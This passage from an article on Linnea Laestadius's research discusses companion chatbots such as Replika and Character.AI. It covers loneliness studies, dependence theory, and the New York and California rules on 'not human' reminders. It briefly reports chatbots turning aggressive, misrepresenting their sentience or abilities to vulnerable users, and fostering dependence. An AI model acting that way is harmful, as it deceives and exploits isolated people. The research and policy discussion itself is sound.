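This is consistent with the 2022 account in two respects. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot, as the lonely posters on r/Replika had said of themselves. Zhang and colleagues also found no sign that companionship use made up for a small social network. But the coefficient shrinks to −0.22, with a confidence interval that reaches zero, in a model that includes the size of people's networks and leaves out intensity, so it depends a good deal on what the researchers adjust for. Diyi Yang, a senior author, told Stanford (2026) that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but the survey measured everyone only once, so it cannot show that anyone became lonelier. Unhappy people may be more likely to look for an artificial companion.

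By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), an article in the Journal of Consumer Research, reports that these apps alleviate loneliness. This does not necessarily contradict the less favorable studies, since a conversation can comfort someone briefly without improving their life over time, and the Replika posts describe both experiences. Talayeh Aledavood, one of Yuan's co-authors, similarly warned users in Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* not to assume that what feels good now will benefit them in the long term.

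*AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026), a September report from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, treats the net effect of AI companions on individuals and society as an open empirical question. The report grew out of a workshop that Stanford organized with the AI company Anthropic. It describes companionship as a way of using a chatbot, whether a general assistant or a dedicated app. If so, the problems described on r/Replika could also arise with many other chatbots. The report does not independently confirm Stanford's survey of Character.AI users, because it draws on that survey and all five of the survey's authors helped write it.

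Neither of the larger studies tested role-taking, the most original idea in the 2022 paper. Yuan's team used software to measure the language of distress, and Zhang's team used a questionnaire about purpose, intensity and disclosure, but neither measured whether users believed that the chatbot needed them. Researchers could ask users this directly and check whether the answer predicts trouble with cutting down better than hours of use do. They could also run an experiment that gives some people a companion that expresses needs and others one that is equally warm but never asks for anything.

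## Her later work and public views on companion chatbots

About two months after the Replika paper appeared online, Luka changed the app again. Paid users had been able to exchange sexual messages with their companions, and some people complained that their Replikas came on too strongly or turned aggressive. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *Replika*, the company responded by turning off the sexual content, which left some subscribers heartbroken. It later restored the feature for existing customers only.

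The Washington Post quoted Laestadius in a March 2023 story about Replika users who complained that their companions had become distant after an update. 80 Level's *Replika Users Say They Formed Emotional Attachments to AI Chatbots* reports the same complaints and dates the update to mid-February 2023. In *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, Tong (2023) profiled one user, a 47-year-old leatherworker named Travis Butterworth, for Reuters. He had designed a companion called Lily Rose when the pandemic closed his business, and their relationship had lasted three years.

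Her team had already seen distress rise after every major update. Unlike the earlier paywall, the 2023 change was the company's response to complaints about the chatbot's behavior. It was at least partly protective, but it hurt people who were attached to the product. Laestadius later raised the possibility that reminding users a chatbot is not human could do the same.

In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a May 2025 feature that first ran in Nature, she warned of "an incredible risk of dependency" on companion chatbots. They respond with endless enthusiasm and can validate an upset user's feelings at any hour, which human relationships rarely offer. This risk comes from chatbots doing what their users want, whereas most of the harms in the 2022 paper involved a chatbot or company behaving badly.

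The same article reported milder findings from Rose Guingrich, a Princeton psychologist. She was running a three-week trial that compared new users of a companion chatbot with people who played word games, and had so far seen no sign of dependency. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the finished trial, with 183 participants. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming.

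That is good evidence against the idea that companions hook everyone who tries them. But Laestadius had in mind people who turn to the chatbot whenever they are upset, perhaps because nobody else is available. The evidence about them is weaker, since an average across 183 people can easily hide a few who fare badly.

### Dependence and the number of alternatives

In *Perspectives on How Sociology Can Advance Theorizing About Human-Chatbot Interaction*, Campos-Castillo, Kang and Laestadius (2026) try to explain which users those would be. The article, a viewpoint in JMIR AI with no new data, applies four sociological theories to chatbots. Power-dependence theory is the most relevant to the Replika findings.

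The theory defines one person's power over another as how much the other depends on them for something valuable, such as money or companionship. People are more dependent when they have fewer other sources for it. Power becomes visible when someone gets what they want despite resistance. In the paper's example, a person who would rather stay home goes to a concert because a friend asks, and is more likely to give in if they have few other friends.

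Suppose that Maya can talk about a bad day with two friends, her sister, a colleague or a chatbot, while Tom has only the chatbot. By a crude measure, which the paper does not use, the chatbot makes up a fifth of Maya's sources of support and all of Tom's. If the company raises the price or changes the chatbot's personality, Maya can cancel with little regret, but Tom would lose his only source of support, so he is likely to pay or put up with the change.

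If Tom and Maya each gain one new friend, Tom's figure falls from 100% to 50%, but Maya's falls only from 20% to about 17%. If the measure is even roughly right, the first human confidant matters far more than the fifth. But the measure wrongly treats all sources as equal. At three in the morning, Maya's friends are asleep and her position is more like Tom's, so the constant availability that Laestadius described to Scientific American matters even for people with friends.

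Campos-Castillo and Laestadius also revise the vocabulary of their 2022 paper, which used "emotional dependence" only for an excessive and dysfunctional attachment. The new paper describes emotional dependency as a continuum that is not harmful in itself. A person becomes "emotionally dependent" after crossing a threshold, and the paper proposes difficulty stopping despite harm as the sign of having crossed it. Tom is high on the continuum from the start, but he crosses the threshold only if the chatbot begins urging him to take risks and he cannot bring himself to leave. Campos-Castillo and colleagues do not know how few alternatives a person must typically have to cross the threshold, and they leave that question to future research.

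They also offer an explanation for role-taking. Sociologists have found that people with less power are more inclined to adopt the other party's point of view, so isolated users would be expected to worry more about their chatbot's feelings. Researchers could test this with a survey. Applying the theory requires treating the conversation as an exchange, but a chatbot has no needs for the user to meet. The paper responds that users believe it does. The company is the one that gains from Tom's dependence, and the paper briefly recommends safeguards on how providers use their power over users.

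Its main design proposal, which follows from the theory, is that chatbots should help people find companionship elsewhere, for instance by teaching them to make friends or referring them to a local club or recreation league. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (UBC News, 2026) reports some support for this from University of British Columbia research, in which building real-world relationships did the most to reduce dependence among users with emotional attachments.

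Such advice would be difficult to deliver because it can fail with someone who has nobody around, as it did in one of the interviews by Yuan's team. A company that earns money from heavy use also has little reason to build a product that sends customers elsewhere. Dohnány et al. (2026) propose that long conversations with chatbots can deepen the felt relationship and increase isolation. If so, chatbot use would itself leave people with fewer alternatives.

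The other three theories get less space here because they bear less on dependence:

- Resource substitution theory holds that people benefit more from any one resource when they have fewer substitutes for it, which may explain why some disadvantaged groups use chatbots more.
- Affect control theory uses ratings of how good, powerful and lively people consider labels such as "friend" or "chatbot" to calculate how jarring an exchange will feel.
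- Fundamental cause of disease theory holds that social conditions such as income affect health by many routes at once, so chatbots should also connect people with services and civic life.

### The New York and California rules

When that paper came out, New York and California already required reminders. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) gives the text of New York's rule, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) summarizes California's law, SB 243. The effective dates come from LexBlog, a network of legal blogs.

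| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who must get repeated reminders | All users | Users the operator knows are minors |
| Timing | At the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if it continues | At least every three hours if an interaction continues |
| Content | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human |
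| Other disclosure | None in this section | A notice to any user if a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human; known minors must also learn that they are interacting with AI |
| Enforcement | State attorney general | Lawsuits by people whom a violation injures, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| In force since | November 5, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |

Campos-Castillo told Higley that New York's notice must also say the companion "is unable to feel human emotion," but the enacted section contains no such wording. An earlier California State Assembly version of SB 243 would have required reminders for every user, which was broader than the enacted rule.

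New York had not changed its article on AI companions by June 2026. That month, a separate bill on companion features for minors was awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's approval, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The January version of California's SB 300 would have tightened the rules on sexual content for minors without altering the three-hour interval. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), an August report from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot legislation in 2026.

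### The argument against reminders

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo published the opinion article *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* in Trends in Cognitive Sciences on February 18, 2026. Newspapers including The Independent covered it. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*, Laestadius limited the paper's claim to "users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation", and both researchers accepted that reminders may be useful in some contexts.

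They start from the observation, based on several studies, that people attached to a chatbot already know it is not human. The Replika users knew this, as did the people Jaime Banks of Syracuse University interviewed when the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023. Banks told Scientific American that they grieved deeply but had no illusions about what they had lost. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) likewise found that users attached emotional significance to exchanges they knew were artificial.

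But a person can know that a chatbot isn't human and still suspect that it is conscious. Laestadius made this point to Kokal and said that policymakers had not really grappled with it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people, all of whom treated the chatbot as a person and received messages that misrepresented its sentience or abilities. These were extreme cases, so they do not show how common such beliefs are, but they do reveal a gap in New York's notice. Telling users that a chatbot is not human does not contradict the belief that it is a conscious machine.

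Research supports both parts of the second premise, that this knowledge encourages people to confide and that confiding strengthens attachment. Participants in Data & Society's *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* described the chatbot as a place to express emotion without consequences, and a review, *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, notes that humanlike traits in counseling chatbots sometimes make people disclose less. On attachment, Campos-Castillo cited decades of research on sharing intimate details. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), published in November, adds that participants expressed dependency on companions after telling them about their problems and receiving support.

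The claim that reminders would therefore increase attachment is an inference, and it fits poorly with the first premise. If users already know that they are talking to a chatbot, a reminder gives them no new reason to confide in it. It could affect them only by bringing to mind something they know but are not thinking about. That may happen, but studies of what users know and disclose cannot establish that it does.

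The prediction that reminders will sadden isolated people depends on the same mechanism, though it is more plausible here. Researchers have described a "bittersweet paradox" in which people draw comfort from a chatbot and feel sad that it is artificial. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. A reminder that prompts this thought during a painful conversation could hurt too. How often that would happen and how long the sadness would last are unknown.

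As a further reason, Laestadius told Kokal that some Replika users had felt suicidal when their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. This is only an analogy, because a companion that suddenly acts like a stranger is a bigger shock than a line of text from the app, especially one the user has seen every day for months. The analogy is closer when the chatbot delivers the notice in its own voice during an intimate exchange. The JMIR AI paper uses affect control theory to suggest a gentler method, in which the chatbot gradually shifts from girlfriend to friend to personal assistant before identifying itself as AI. Nobody knows yet whether users would find that kinder or just confusing.

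The most serious claim is that a reminder could add to suicidal thinking by suggesting that the companion exists in another reality, which the user might try to reach. This claim rests on individual cases. A 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide in 2024 after conversations with a Character.AI companion, and the JMIR AI paper infers from reports of their last exchange that he knew it was an AI and may have wanted to join it. Campos-Castillo also told Higley about two teenagers who had written a phrase associated with an online community devoted to "shifting" into alternate realities. She said it was unclear whether that interest had led to risky chatbot use or whether outside stress and mental health problems had caused both.

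These cases justify caution about the wording of reminders, especially for minors. They don't show that a reminder caused or contributed to any death, and they cannot show whether reminders have helped other people.

### The case for reminders

Some professionals disagree with Laestadius. Kokal pointed out to her that an expert panel of the American Psychological Association had issued a health advisory encouraging developers to build in these notifications. The researchers at UBC News also think reminders within the chat could help, partly because they found that some users do not know chatbots are not real. A notice gives those users information they need.

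Legislators also wanted the notices to interrupt long sessions, a purpose that the argument about what users know does not address. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* lists the notices under the instruction to "interrupt extended use." According to WSHU (2025), a public radio station, Hochul said that companions store users' preferences and are meant to keep them engaged, and that the law should help limit exploitation. California's notice tells minors to take a break. An interruption might be useful even if everyone already knows what the notice says, and a state could require the break without the statement about not being human.

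However, the three-hour notice probably reaches few people. In an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular companion users, more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Most adult users in New York would therefore see only the notice at the start, when they are less likely to be in the middle of a distressing conversation. Those who reach three hours may include both the people who would gain most from an interruption and those whom Laestadius thinks a badly timed reminder could harm.

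Later research supports her emphasis on timing more than her prediction of harm. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a platform modeled on Character.AI and followed 102 experienced users through a week of daily conversations and a week without any. Their paper, *Beyond Her*, cites the reminders article. Participants who began with problems such as depression or loneliness felt better while chatting, but their moods fluctuated more, and some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. Risky content in their conversations also appeared less predictably.

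Deng and colleagues conclude that fixed safeguards suit these users poorly and that protections should respond to changes in mood and behavior. A timer that runs for three hours regardless of the conversation is a fixed safeguard. But all the participants used the chatbots, so the study cannot separate the effect of chatting from that of other events during the two weeks. It also did not test a reminder.

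*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that people seek emotional support from AI deliberately. Laestadius's argument concerns users who do, but someone who starts by asking for help with work and gradually begins to confide may never have thought about what the relationship is, and could benefit from being prompted to.

Waiting also has risks. The Virginia commission accepts that there is little evidence that chatbot design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it recommends legislation anyway. It argues that scientific evidence came too slowly to guide policy on social media and that companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective. This argument strongly supports acting on chatbots but gives less support to any particular measure, and the commission itself wants legislatures to review the effects of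 whatever they pass.

### What she supports

Laestadius told Kokal that she was "fully supportive of guardrails" and that the law should forbid chatbots from lying to users about what they are. She would also ban marketing that is ambiguous about this.

Such a ban addresses the source of a false belief, whereas a periodic notice tries to correct it afterwards. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* recommends more broadly that general-purpose chatbots not misstate their sentience or express romantic or platonic interest in users. The New York bill on minors would also restrict chatbots that pose as human, according to Digital Watch's *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots*. Deciding what counts as a lie is difficult. A chatbot that says it is human plainly breaks such a rule, but a court might struggle with one that answers "I might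 be" when asked whether it is sentient.

Laestadius wants research into when to send reminders and when to pause them. She told Kokal that the most important people to study are those in emotional crisis, a state that is hard to reproduce in a laboratory and hard to get ethics approval to study. Chatbot companies already hold records of conversations with people in crisis, and she would like them to share this data with outside researchers and commit in advance to publishing the findings, whatever they are.

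She said this would happen "in an ideal world". Companies have obvious reasons to refuse, some of them good, since the records are extremely private. California will require annual reports from July 2027, but ETO AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* indicates that these will cover matters such as how often an operator referred users to crisis services. Such counts will not show what users did after reading that their companion was not human.
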